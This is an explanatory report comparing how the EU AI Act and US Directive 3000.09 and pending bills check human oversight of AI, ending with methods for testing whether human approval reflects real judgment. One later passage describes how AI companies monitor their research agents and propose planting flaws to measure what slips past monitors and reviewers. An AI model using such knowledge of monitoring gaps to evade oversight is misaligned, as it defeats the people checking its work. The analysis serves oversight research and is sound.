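Once a system is in use, its logs are the main evidence of compliance. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system.

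The Act does not list the events that a CV-ranking tool must log. The recruiter's overrides arguably belong in the log, since it is difficult to monitor a tool without knowing how often its users disagree with it. But a provider could claim that a record of each ranking is enough. AESIA advises recording both the tool's proposal and the person's final action, which would cover overrides, but its advice is not binding.

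The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification. At a minimum, those logs must contain:

- the start and end of each use of the system
- the database it searched
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An investigator could therefore find out which two officers confirmed a false match at an airport. The Act does not require the log to record how long each officer looked at the images or whether one had seen the other's answer. The start and end times do not provide this information, because a single "use" of a camera system might last a whole shift. If a law exempts the agency from the two-person check in Article 14(5), it is also unclear whom the log has to identify, because the logging rule refers to that check.

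Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The record of what the recruiter did may therefore be gone after six months, even though the design documents are kept for ten years. An applicant who learns a year later that the retailer hired someone with a much weaker CV could find that this record no longer exists. Keeping the logs longer carries its own risks, because they contain personal data about applicants and can be used to monitor recruiters.

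Standards could specify which events to log. A European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Smith's *AI regulation, standards and reality* (2026) noted in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final.

### Monitoring, incidents, inspections and fines

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance and use them to update its risk assessment. Deployers supply some of the data. If a provider found that recruiters across all its customers changed one ranking in a thousand, it would have good reason to investigate whether the tool was excellent or the recruiters had stopped reviewing its rankings.

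Providers must also report serious incidents. According to the law firm CMS, these are death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A tool that led an employer to discriminate against women could fall into the last group, though a careless but non-discriminatory rejection probably would not. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, which gives the text as it stood before the July amendments.

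Incident reports are a poor way to detect automation bias. A recruiter who trusts the tool too much does not notice its mistakes, so she has nothing to report.

Market surveillance authorities can check compliance without waiting for a report. The European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out who they are and what they can demand. The financial supervisor normally oversees a bank's credit scoring. The data protection authority or a similarly independent body oversees biometric systems that police or border agencies use. Where their task requires it, authorities get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the documents and tests have not been enough.

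Article 74 also applies the EU's general law on product inspections to AI. That law allows unannounced inspections and lets inspectors use a false identity to obtain a product and examine it. An authority could get access to the CV tool under a false identity and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. For AI systems, these powers extend to deployers, so an authority can investigate the retailer as well as the software firm.

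Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines, under the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The Act caps the fines, and The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101* summarises the limits:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other breaches, including those of the duties on human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
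| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A retail chain with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for failing to support its overseers properly. For a software firm with a turnover of €10 million, the limit would be €300,000.

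### A rejected applicant's complaint

Suppose that in 2028 the retailer uses a tool that came onto the market that year and rejects an applicant, who believes the recruiter merely clicked "accept" on the tool's ranking. Under Article 86, she can ask the retailer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, although according to EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, this right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take her complaint into account in its work but does not have to rule on her case.

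If the authority investigates, it could demand the following records.

| Record | Who has it | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation and test reports | Provider | Which oversight measures the provider chose, and whether it tested them on users | How the retailer's recruiters behave |
| Instructions for use | Both | What the provider told the retailer about limits, training and workload | Whether anyone followed them |
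| Training and test data | Provider | Whether the data under-represent applicants like her | Why this recruiter agreed with the tool |
| Logs | Whichever company controls them | When the tool ranked her and, if it records such events, whether the recruiter opened her CV and when she clicked | What the recruiter was thinking, and anything she did outside the tool |
| Monitoring data | Provider | Whether recruiters elsewhere ever change the ranking | Whether they were right to agree |
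| Staff rotas and training records | Retailer, if it kept them | Who oversaw the tool, with what preparation and how much time | Whether she used that time to read |

The logs would be the most useful evidence, if they still exist and recorded the right events. If they show that the recruiter accepted 400 rankings in four minutes without opening a CV, the applicant would almost certainly be right. If they show that her application was open for two minutes, the recruiter may have been reading it or talking on the phone. Even a very quick click doesn't prove that the recruiter skipped the review, because the recruiter may have read the CVs on paper that morning.

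The authority would also have to connect the click to a breach of the Act. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the recruiter to assess every application. If the provider's instructions set a limit of 60 cases an hour and the retailer's rota allowed the recruiter two hours for 400, the authority would have a strong case against the retailer. Without such a limit, it would have to argue that the retailer failed to give the recruiter the "necessary support" by allowing only two hours, or that the provider had designed a tool nobody could oversee effectively under foreseeable conditions. If the recruiter was well trained and had plenty of time but was careless, perhaps neither company broke the Act.

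The authority might not even find a description of how the retailer organised its oversight. Public bodies, private companies providing public services and deployers of credit-scoring systems must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe in the assessment how they will carry out the oversight measures, and notify the authority of the results. A city council hiring with the same tool would have to do this, but an ordinary retailer would not.

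The applicant would gain little directly if she succeeded. She would not receive the fine, and the authority must keep what it obtains from the companies confidential. For compensation, she would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination or data protection rules.

### Whether the checks reach behaviour

Critics can fairly object that self-assessment checks documents and not behaviour. The maker of the CV tool decides which oversight measures are appropriate, how to test them and what result is good enough, then confirms that its own file is complete. The EDPS warns that common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are often too optimistic. A provider that shares those assumptions could write a consistent and honest file for oversight measures that do not work.

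Defenders of the system can reply that authorities can do more than read the file. They can demand the data behind it, test the software, inspect the retailer without warning and impose large fines, so a provider has reason to expect that someone may check its claims. Product law generally works this way. Requiring a notified body to approve every hiring tool would be slow and expensive, and would examine only the provider's side.

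The reply is convincing about the software, because an authority can run the tool on thousands of CVs and measure how often it ranks good applicants too low, without relying on the provider's file. The authority cannot recreate the afternoon the recruiter spent working, so testing her would require a new exercise, such as a planted-error test. The Act requires the retailer to cooperate with authorities, but it does not expressly require it to have its staff take such a test.

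The reply also depends on authorities having enough staff to use their powers. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, far too many to inspect individually. Member states have also been slow to prepare, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) refers to delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. Most providers of hiring tools can therefore expect no one outside the company to read their oversight file unless something goes wrong or someone complains. An applicant can complain only if she suspects that the review was a formality, and a rejection letter rarely shows whether it was.

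## How compliance is checked under Directive 3000.09

A rejected job applicant in Europe can complain to an authority that neither built nor uses the hiring tool. Directive 3000.09 gives people harmed by a weapon no right to an explanation and no office to complain to. If an American autonomous drone mistook a fishing boat for a patrol vessel and sank it, the owner's family could write to the military command, a journalist or a member of Congress, and the military might investigate or offer a payment. But the directive would not oblige anyone to tell the family whether the three senior officials had ever reviewed the drone.

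Almost all the checking happens inside the department, and Congress does most of the rest.

### Who can check, and what each can see

| Who | What they can see | What they can easily miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three reviewing officials and their working group | The design, test results, training and intended use of weapons that reach them | Exempt weapons, and how crews use an approved one |
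| Operational test office | Performance in realistic trials of weapons under its oversight | Other weapons, and most use in combat |
| Military lawyers | Each weapon the department plans to acquire or modify, and its intended use | Whether an operator thought before approving |
| Inspector general | Most departmental records, once an inquiry is open | Whatever nobody asks the office to examine |
| Congress | Reports, briefings and testimony, some of them classified | Whatever the department leaves out |

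The reviewing officials examine a weapon in detail before it enters service, but the directive requires another review only if the weapon has changed substantially. Whether they see it at all depends first on the people developing it. Horowitz described the working group as a kind of clearing house for staff who want to know whether their system needs review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A programme that instead decides by itself that its weapon is exempt has to document the decision, but the directive does not require it to send the document to the three officials, so a mistaken exemption could last as long as the weapon does.

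The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the nearest the department has to an independent examiner. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the services would judge their own weapons strictly, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. Two years later the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after realistic tests showed that it added too little to the Army's defences. Directive 3000.09 requires the director to oversee standards for realistic tests and evaluate whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them. The office is well placed to find out whether tired soldiers notice a wrong target when an opponent is trying to fool them.

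The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reports, and Hegseth had already ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make the office also responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as expected against adaptive opponents. That assignment is in the annual defence policy bill, but the office's money comes from a separate spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the spending bill in mid-November, and it is unconfirmed whether Congress will accept the cut. If it does, the office will probably have to examine fewer weapons or rely more on data from the military services that want them.

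Lawyers provide the widest internal check because they must also review exempt weapons. But they assess whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, not whether its operators will exercise judgment. A screen that encourages operators to approve targets by reflex might pass, since a careful operator could still use it lawfully. The department does not normally publish these reviews.

The inspector general can audit programmes, demand records and take complaints from staff. The directive gives the office no part in the senior review, so the office would have to open an inquiry into autonomous weapons on its own initiative or at the request of Congress. By law, the Secretary can stop some inquiries to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress.

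### What the department tells Congress and the public

Congress has added reporting duties through successive defence acts. The act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. If the department has issued the update that President Trump ordered in June, the committees should hear of it quickly. The act for 2025 added annual updates on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described when the bill came out. The act for 2026 deals with notification of waivers.

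With this information, the committees can ask why the department approved a particular weapon or why the Deputy Secretary waived the review for another. They are less likely to learn about a doubtful exemption. An exempt weapon might appear among the deployments, but the department would have no approval or waiver to report for it.

The value of a reporting duty also depends on the quality of the answers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the President's June memorandum calls for "maintaining rigorous oversight" of military AI but does not specify who would conduct it. A critic quoted there says that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

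The Defense Department tells the public far less than it tells Congress. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop asked for months whether the department had reviewed or approved any autonomous weapon. A spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", and Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, gave much the same answer. Another official said the new process had started but that the details were "not unclassified". When asked whether silence was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no explicit reason for it. In December 2024 DefenseScoop still described officials as tight-lipped.

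An outsider therefore cannot distinguish between a weapon that passed a demanding review, one that was exempt and one that received a waiver.

### The Senate committee's proposal

The annual defence bill authorises military programmes and sets many of the rules for them. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, considers it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. In June, the Senate committee approved its 2027 version by 18 votes to nine, according to *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* in Inside Unmanned Systems.

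The draft defense bill's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. They also draw on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules into the draft, so they have had some support from both parties.

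The draft would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without such judgment. Putting the phrase in a statute would not make it easier to apply.

The Coons–Reed bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), came closer to a definition. It would set two levels of human judgment, one for systems that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail and one for systems that pose a moderate to high risk. This sensibly ties the need for judgment to the harm a failure could do. However, nearly every lethal weapon would belong in the second group, and the level describes the danger without specifying what an operator has to know before firing.

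The committee also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The text reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) defines this as a person's ability to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise it, intervene or end its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. But the definition requires the ability to supervise and intervene only "when appropriate given system design", so a missile designed without a way to recall it could arguably qualify. Kelly's bill, in the version on GovInfo, contains the same qualification and requires the functions only "to the maximum extent practicable".

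The list of functions is more concrete. As Arms Control Today summarises it, people must be able to supervise the system, intervene in or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must also give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of target selection data and logic.

Records of each engagement would probably be the most useful addition. The directive requires technology that relevant staff can audit, but it does not expressly require such records. With them, an investigator might discover that the drone had mistaken the fishing boat's winch for a gun, but might not learn whether an operator had looked at the picture.

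The incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, including cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The bill would require the department to model the repository on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially so that others can learn from them. The model suits the problem well, since an operator who nearly approved a strike on an ally has little reason to report it if the report could end his career. The repository would record wrong targets that a crew caught and strikes that later turned out to be wrong, but not mistakes that nobody discovered.

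The committee's rules would also cover some targeting software that falls outside the directive. They apply to AI used in lethal targeting if it helps to validate a target, decide whether to engage it, acquire it or calculate how to attack it. Validation includes verifying what the target is. If an officer relied on a program's evidence to validate a target, the supplier would have a weak argument that the program only suggests candidates.

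In another respect, the draft may cover less than the directive. Under the draft, a weapon would not count as autonomous solely because it guides itself in the final part of its flight towards "a target class designated by a human operator". Munitions that search for any tank of a chosen model count as autonomous under the directive, but some of them could fall outside the draft's definition. The rules might still apply to those that use AI to acquire their targets.

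The draft would write senior review into law. A committee summary cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* mentions reviews of both autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. The reviewers might change, because the clause on the working group lists the officials the group would support at each stage of review and leaves out the Under Secretary for Policy. Under the directive, that official takes part in both stages and is the only civilian reviewer whose main job is not developing or buying weapons.

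The section ends with a provision that its rules must not prevent the rapid development and deployment of AI-based capabilities in a crisis or war. The committee intends the rules to last only until the technology needs less direct oversight. Department lawyers could rely heavily on this language during a war.

Another part of the draft would require an assessment of whether reliance on AI weakens soldiers' skills, including whether it leads to over-reliance and misplaced confidence in a system's output. The research may include controlled experiments that compare performance with and without AI, and the first report would be due within a year of enactment. The assessment would not certify any particular crew, but it could give the three officials better evidence than a training syllabus does.

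### The HALO Act and the House bill

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. It would require much more evidence than the committee does.

| Matter | Senate committee's draft | HALO Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Lethal autonomous weapons, and AI that supports validating, acquiring or engaging targets | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or engage targets |
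| Engagement records | Target selection data and logic | The same, plus what the operators and the accountable commander did |
| Who runs the incident repository | The Secretary of Defense | The operational test office |
| Reports to Congress | Once a year until January 2037, with no list of required contents | Twice a year, covering how effective human oversight was, civilian casualties and weapons that do not comply |

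Schiff's requirement to record what people did is important because a log of the machine's reasoning alone would not show if an operator approved the attack on the fishing boat two seconds after the image appeared. His bill also suggests, but does not require, testing whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation.

The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Secretary would then have another 180 days to review every covered weapon in use. He would have to stop using any weapon that he could not attest was compliant. But the plan for fixing such a weapon would have to include any justification for its "continued use", and a later report would have to justify keeping non-compliant weapons in the field. The bill therefore seems to leave open whether the ban has exceptions.

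HALO is weaker on targeting software. Its main requirements exempt systems that are not weapons and systems whose only purpose and result is to identify potential targets. A headquarters program that ranks targets would most naturally be exempt, whereas the committee's draft might cover it.

The House bill relies more on the department to write the rules. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the bill orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, and its committee version would extend the directive to mission planning. A policy is easier than a law to revise when technology changes, but also easier to weaken, since a president can order a new one without asking Congress, as Trump did in June.

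Three House members, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, have proposed a firmer rule in their own bill. According to Axios, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, except for missile defence. Because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough, so one person watching ten drones might satisfy the rule without approving any of their attacks.

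### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Autonomous weapons do not seem to have been the main obstacle. The *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, from the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, had praised the committee's "strong bipartisan work".

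The Senate's version had already stalled. A motion to take it up failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and LegiScan lists another motion on 27 July. The House also arranged to attach its bill to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, and Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass it.

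On 18 September POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, reported that the two chambers were about to begin negotiating a joint text. The Senate could negotiate from its committee's draft without first passing a bill. As of early December 2026, no agreement has been confirmed, so the new rules are best treated as proposals. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses.

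### The case for keeping reviews secret

The department has not explained its silence, but it could give a good reason. Confirming that a particular missile went through senior review would reveal something about how it works, because a purely semi-autonomous missile does not need that review. An enemy planning to jam the missile's link to its operator would learn that the missile might keep searching without the link. Test reports could reveal more, such as which decoys fooled the seeker and in what weather.

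Secrecy can also make internal reviews more honest, because an engineer may describe a fault more frankly to people who can fix it than in a document that a rival company or a foreign government will read. The reviewers can also see classified intelligence about enemy weapons, and it is hard to judge whether a test was realistic without it.

Military discipline is another check. A commander who uses a weapon recklessly or outside its approval can be relieved of command or court-martialled, whereas the AI Act's fines fall mainly on organisations. The services also have a strong interest in weapons that work, because their own troops are often the first to suffer when one fails. By contrast, a software firm whose tool rejects a good applicant may never notice the loss.

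But this interest is much weaker when the victims are foreign civilians. Discipline also depends on the chain of command, whose members may have approved the weapon, written its procedures or ordered the mission. A court-martial tries individuals for offences. If a crew followed its training and relied on a misleading interface, there may be nobody to convict, even though the weapon should never have passed its review.

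Outside checks are most useful for problems like this, which insiders have little reason to expose. The checks do not have to be public, because members of Congress and cleared staff can read classified reports. The risk of informing an enemy is therefore a weak reason for withholding reviews from them. Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, which gives it some leverage when it asks questions. But its members have many other things to read, and they cannot tell the fisherman's family what a classified report contains.

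### What the department could publish

A good deal of information about the reviews would not reveal how any weapon works. The department could publish yearly totals for:

- reviews started, approved, refused and sent back for changes
- programmes withdrawn before a decision
- waivers, with the length of each
- decisions that a weapon was exempt, by type of exemption
- approved weapons that returned for review after a modification
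- incidents and near misses, by general cause

These figures would need careful reading. Twenty approvals and no refusals could mean that officials approve everything, or that weak programmes are withdrawn before officials review them. The number withdrawn or sent back would help show which. Many exemptions might be harmless if most were for ships' defensive guns, but a high number would at least prompt Congress to check a sample.

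Even a total can reveal which weapon was reviewed if the number is small. If the department reported one review in a year when it had announced only one new drone, readers could guess that the drone was the weapon reviewed. It could avoid this by combining several years or publishing after a delay. Grouping waivers in the same way would reduce the risk of identifying a weapon, and the total would still show how often the department skips the review.

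Test standards could also be made public. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), Kelly's separate bill, would have the operational test office publish standards for the AI in autonomous weapons, unclassified as far as practicable, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. A published benchmark could require crews to reject a certain share of false targets under time pressure, without disclosing which false targets a particular weapon is prone to misidentify. Outside researchers could then judge whether the standard was demanding enough, even if the test results stayed secret.

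The department's 2019 statement was itself a total. Zero was the easiest figure to publish, because it could not point to any weapon.

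## How to test whether approval reflected judgment

An investigator looking into a rejected job application or a mistaken strike could try to verify that a person could have intervened, that a person approved the output, and that the approval depended on the merits of the case. An approval depended on the merits if the reviewer would probably have rejected the output had it been wrong.

The usual records are design documents and type approvals, which can prove that an override button exists and works, and logs, which can prove that someone clicked "accept" at 3.14 pm. But a recruiter's click may look the same in the log whether or not they read the CV. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening actual control.

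*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. An override button gives the overseer causal power but not the other three.

To find out whether the reviewer would have rejected a wrong output, the investigator needs to know how the reviewer responds to many right and wrong outputs under the same conditions.

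### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying overseers with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for tasks such as finding tumours on scans. It treats the reviewer as a detector of errors and measures two rates:

- hit rate *H* = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs
- false-alarm rate *F* = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

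The miss rate is 1 − *H*. A reviewer who ignores the merits will reject right and wrong outputs about equally often, so *H* and *F* will be roughly the same. If her decisions depend on the merits, *H* will be clearly higher than *F*.

The theory also separates how well a reviewer can tell right from wrong (sensitivity) from how readily she rejects things (response bias). The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a *d′* of about 2, and so does one with rates of 98% and 50%. The two can tell right from wrong about equally well, but the second rejects outputs much more readily, including half of the good ones. Which of them an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

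A hit rate alone can therefore be badly misleading, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, even when a detailed account of the checking accompanied the recommendation. But as these accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. People may react differently to such accounts, but the same measurement problem applies to them.

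### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations already have the data to calculate an override rate, the share of outputs a reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 30. Reviewer A rejects only wrong outputs, while reviewer B chooses hers at random. Assume that a rejection corrects a wrong output but makes a correct one wrong.

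| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 of 50 | 1.5 of 50 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 of 950 | 28.5 of 950 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 3% |
| Errors left | 20 | 77 |

Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors, while Reviewer B adds more errors than she removes. The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and only Reviewer A meets that standard.

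The override rate still has some use when the system's error rate is known. If *e* is the error rate, the override rate is *e* × *H* + (1 − *e*) × *F*, where *H* is the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides) and *F* is the share of correct outputs she overrides. The hit rate therefore cannot exceed the override rate divided by *e*. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer overrides 1%, she has caught at most a fifth of the errors, however good her reasons were. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI that writes and tests software, applies this reasoning to the extreme case and treats someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero as not reviewing. A low override rate can thus reveal a bad reviewer, but a higher one does not prove that she is good, because she may be overriding correct outputs. The calculation also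 needs the error rate for the cases she handled, and the provider's figure may come from quite different applicants.

### Planted-error tests

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows that. If a retailer knew which applicants its tool had misjudged, it would not need a recruiter to look for them. A planted-error test involves slipping outputs known to be wrong into the reviewer's work and counting how many she catches.

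The more errors the tester plants, the more the result can prove. If the reviewer's true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance that she misses none of *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on her miss rate is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%. This bound is about 3/*n*, so if she catches all 60 of 60 planted errors, the tester can be fairly confident that she misses no more than about 5%. If she misses one of the 60, the bound rises to nearly 8%. Ten planted errors prove very little, because even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

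If a retailer or bank planted errors in 3% of its 200 daily cases, it would have 60 planted errors after ten working days. If the system is wrong once in a thousand cases, it would take 300 working days to produce 60 real errors, and someone would still have to identify them.

The bound applies only to errors like the planted ones, under the same conditions. If all 60 planted errors were forklift drivers whom the tool had ranked at the top of the list for a store manager's job, the retailer would learn almost nothing about whether its recruiter notices a good applicant in 60th place. A useful test has to include omissions and run at the normal workload. It also needs outputs known to be right, to measure false alarms.

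Testers should plant errors in everything the machine produces, including output the reviewer may never open. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose this for AI companies, whose own AI agents now do much of the research. At one of them, Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. The paper proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. The same applies to the recruiter who reads 20 of 400 applications at random. If a test covered only the CVs she opened, she could score 80% while finding only 4% of all the misjudged applicants.

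When a reviewer fails to correct a planted error, the tester should find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, or noticing a problem, from the power to intervene. A recruiter who noticed a bad ranking but had no time or authority to change it needs a different remedy from one who never noticed it.

AESIA keeps its forced error mode out of live use, which makes sense when an error could affect a real patient's insulin dose. For hiring, the retailer could plant errors in live work by adding fictional applicants, so that no real applicant loses a job if the recruiter misses an error. The software would have to withdraw the fictional applicants before anyone invited them to an interview.

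### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in live work for many years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. Missing a fictional threat does no harm because the object was never in the bag.

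The planted images also help screeners stay alert. People are more likely to overlook things they rarely see, and real bombs are extremely rare. Planted images make threats appear more often, and since the screener doesn't know which are fictional, this should help her find real ones too. Planting errors could therefore partly remedy the inattention that very reliable machines produce, but the hit rate measured during planting may not hold once the planting stops.

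In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how far the scores can be trusted, using about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough to keep average hit rates below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

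That is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a result affects someone's job. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images by the standard formula they used, and 0.9 would take nearly 390. The screeners averaged about 1,650 each over the four years, which is more than enough for either. A recruiter who fills two posts a year would never see that many planted applicants. Her employer or the provider could pool results from many recruiters, but that would test the tool and the working conditions, not the individual recruiter.

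The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is the best evidence that planted errors measure real skill, but an earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. Screeners at one airport also thought about a third of the fictional images looked unrealistic, and a screener who recognises a test image by its poor quality may score well without being good at finding bombs.

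Such a programme can be poorly run, as American experience shows. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration had incomplete results from its fictional threats for every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The agency had not analysed the results it did have at the national level. In 2015 it also concluded that pass rates from one of its two covert testing programmes were probably too high, and it hired a contractor to run independent tests. An employer that tests its own reviewers has the same reason to prefer high pass rates.

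American clinical laboratories undergo a similar check. Alongside real patients' samples, they must test samples whose correct results are withheld from them, or face sanctions. But Pistillo and colleagues found no one who had run and published a comparable test of the people who review AI agents' work. They also expect such tests to overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

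### Other signs of judgment

Time per case is the easiest sign to collect, but a long time proves little. How the time varies between cases is more informative than the average. Someone who is assessing cases should usually take longer over difficult ones, so 90 seconds for every application is suspicious. A company could defeat the measure by disabling the "accept" button for the first minute.

Another method is to give some of the same cases to reviewers who have not seen the machine's answer. Suppose software recommends refusing 100 loans. Officers who see the recommendation refuse 97 of them, while officers who don't see it refuse 70. The gap of 27 shows how strongly the software influences decisions, even if nobody knows which decisions were right. This makes the method very useful for refused loans, because nobody learns whether they would have been repaid. But the influence may be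 beneficial if the software is more accurate than the officers, so the gap justifies investigating those 27 cases but doesn't prove automation bias. A bank could shrink the gap by choosing easy cases or letting the two groups talk, so someone outside the bank should select the cases at random.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests having the same reviewer record a judgment before she sees the machine's, then tracking how often the two differ. This may also improve the decision. But a reviewer in a hurry can enter anything and then switch to the machine's answer. Cases where the correct answer is known, including those with planted errors, will show whether her first answers are better than guesses.

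Written reasons are harder to interpret. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring them for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons for both removes the incentive to agree just to avoid typing. But a reviewer can copy the software's own explanation or have a chatbot write one. Copying is harder if she must cite a relevant fact from the file that the software did not mention, though she may still have decided first and looked for the fact afterwards.

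People can game planted-error tests too. Reviewers may warn each other about this week's fictional applicant, or reject everything that looks slightly odd. Managers may plant errors that nobody could miss. Random timing, fresh material and a count of false alarms make these tactics harder. Tying pay to a single measure would be a mistake, because each measure becomes easier to fake once people know it is the one that counts. Using several measures helps because a reviewer who fakes her review times and her reasons will still tend to miss planted errors.

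### What carries over to combat

The method transfers most easily to simulators and exercises, where the trainers know which aircraft are friendly. A warship's crew could face a series of attacks in which the system sometimes labels a returning helicopter as a missile. Refusing to fire would count as a hit if the target was the helicopter and as a false alarm if it was a real missile. Both rates matter even more here than in an office, because a crew that avoids every friendly-fire incident by hesitating may lose the ship.

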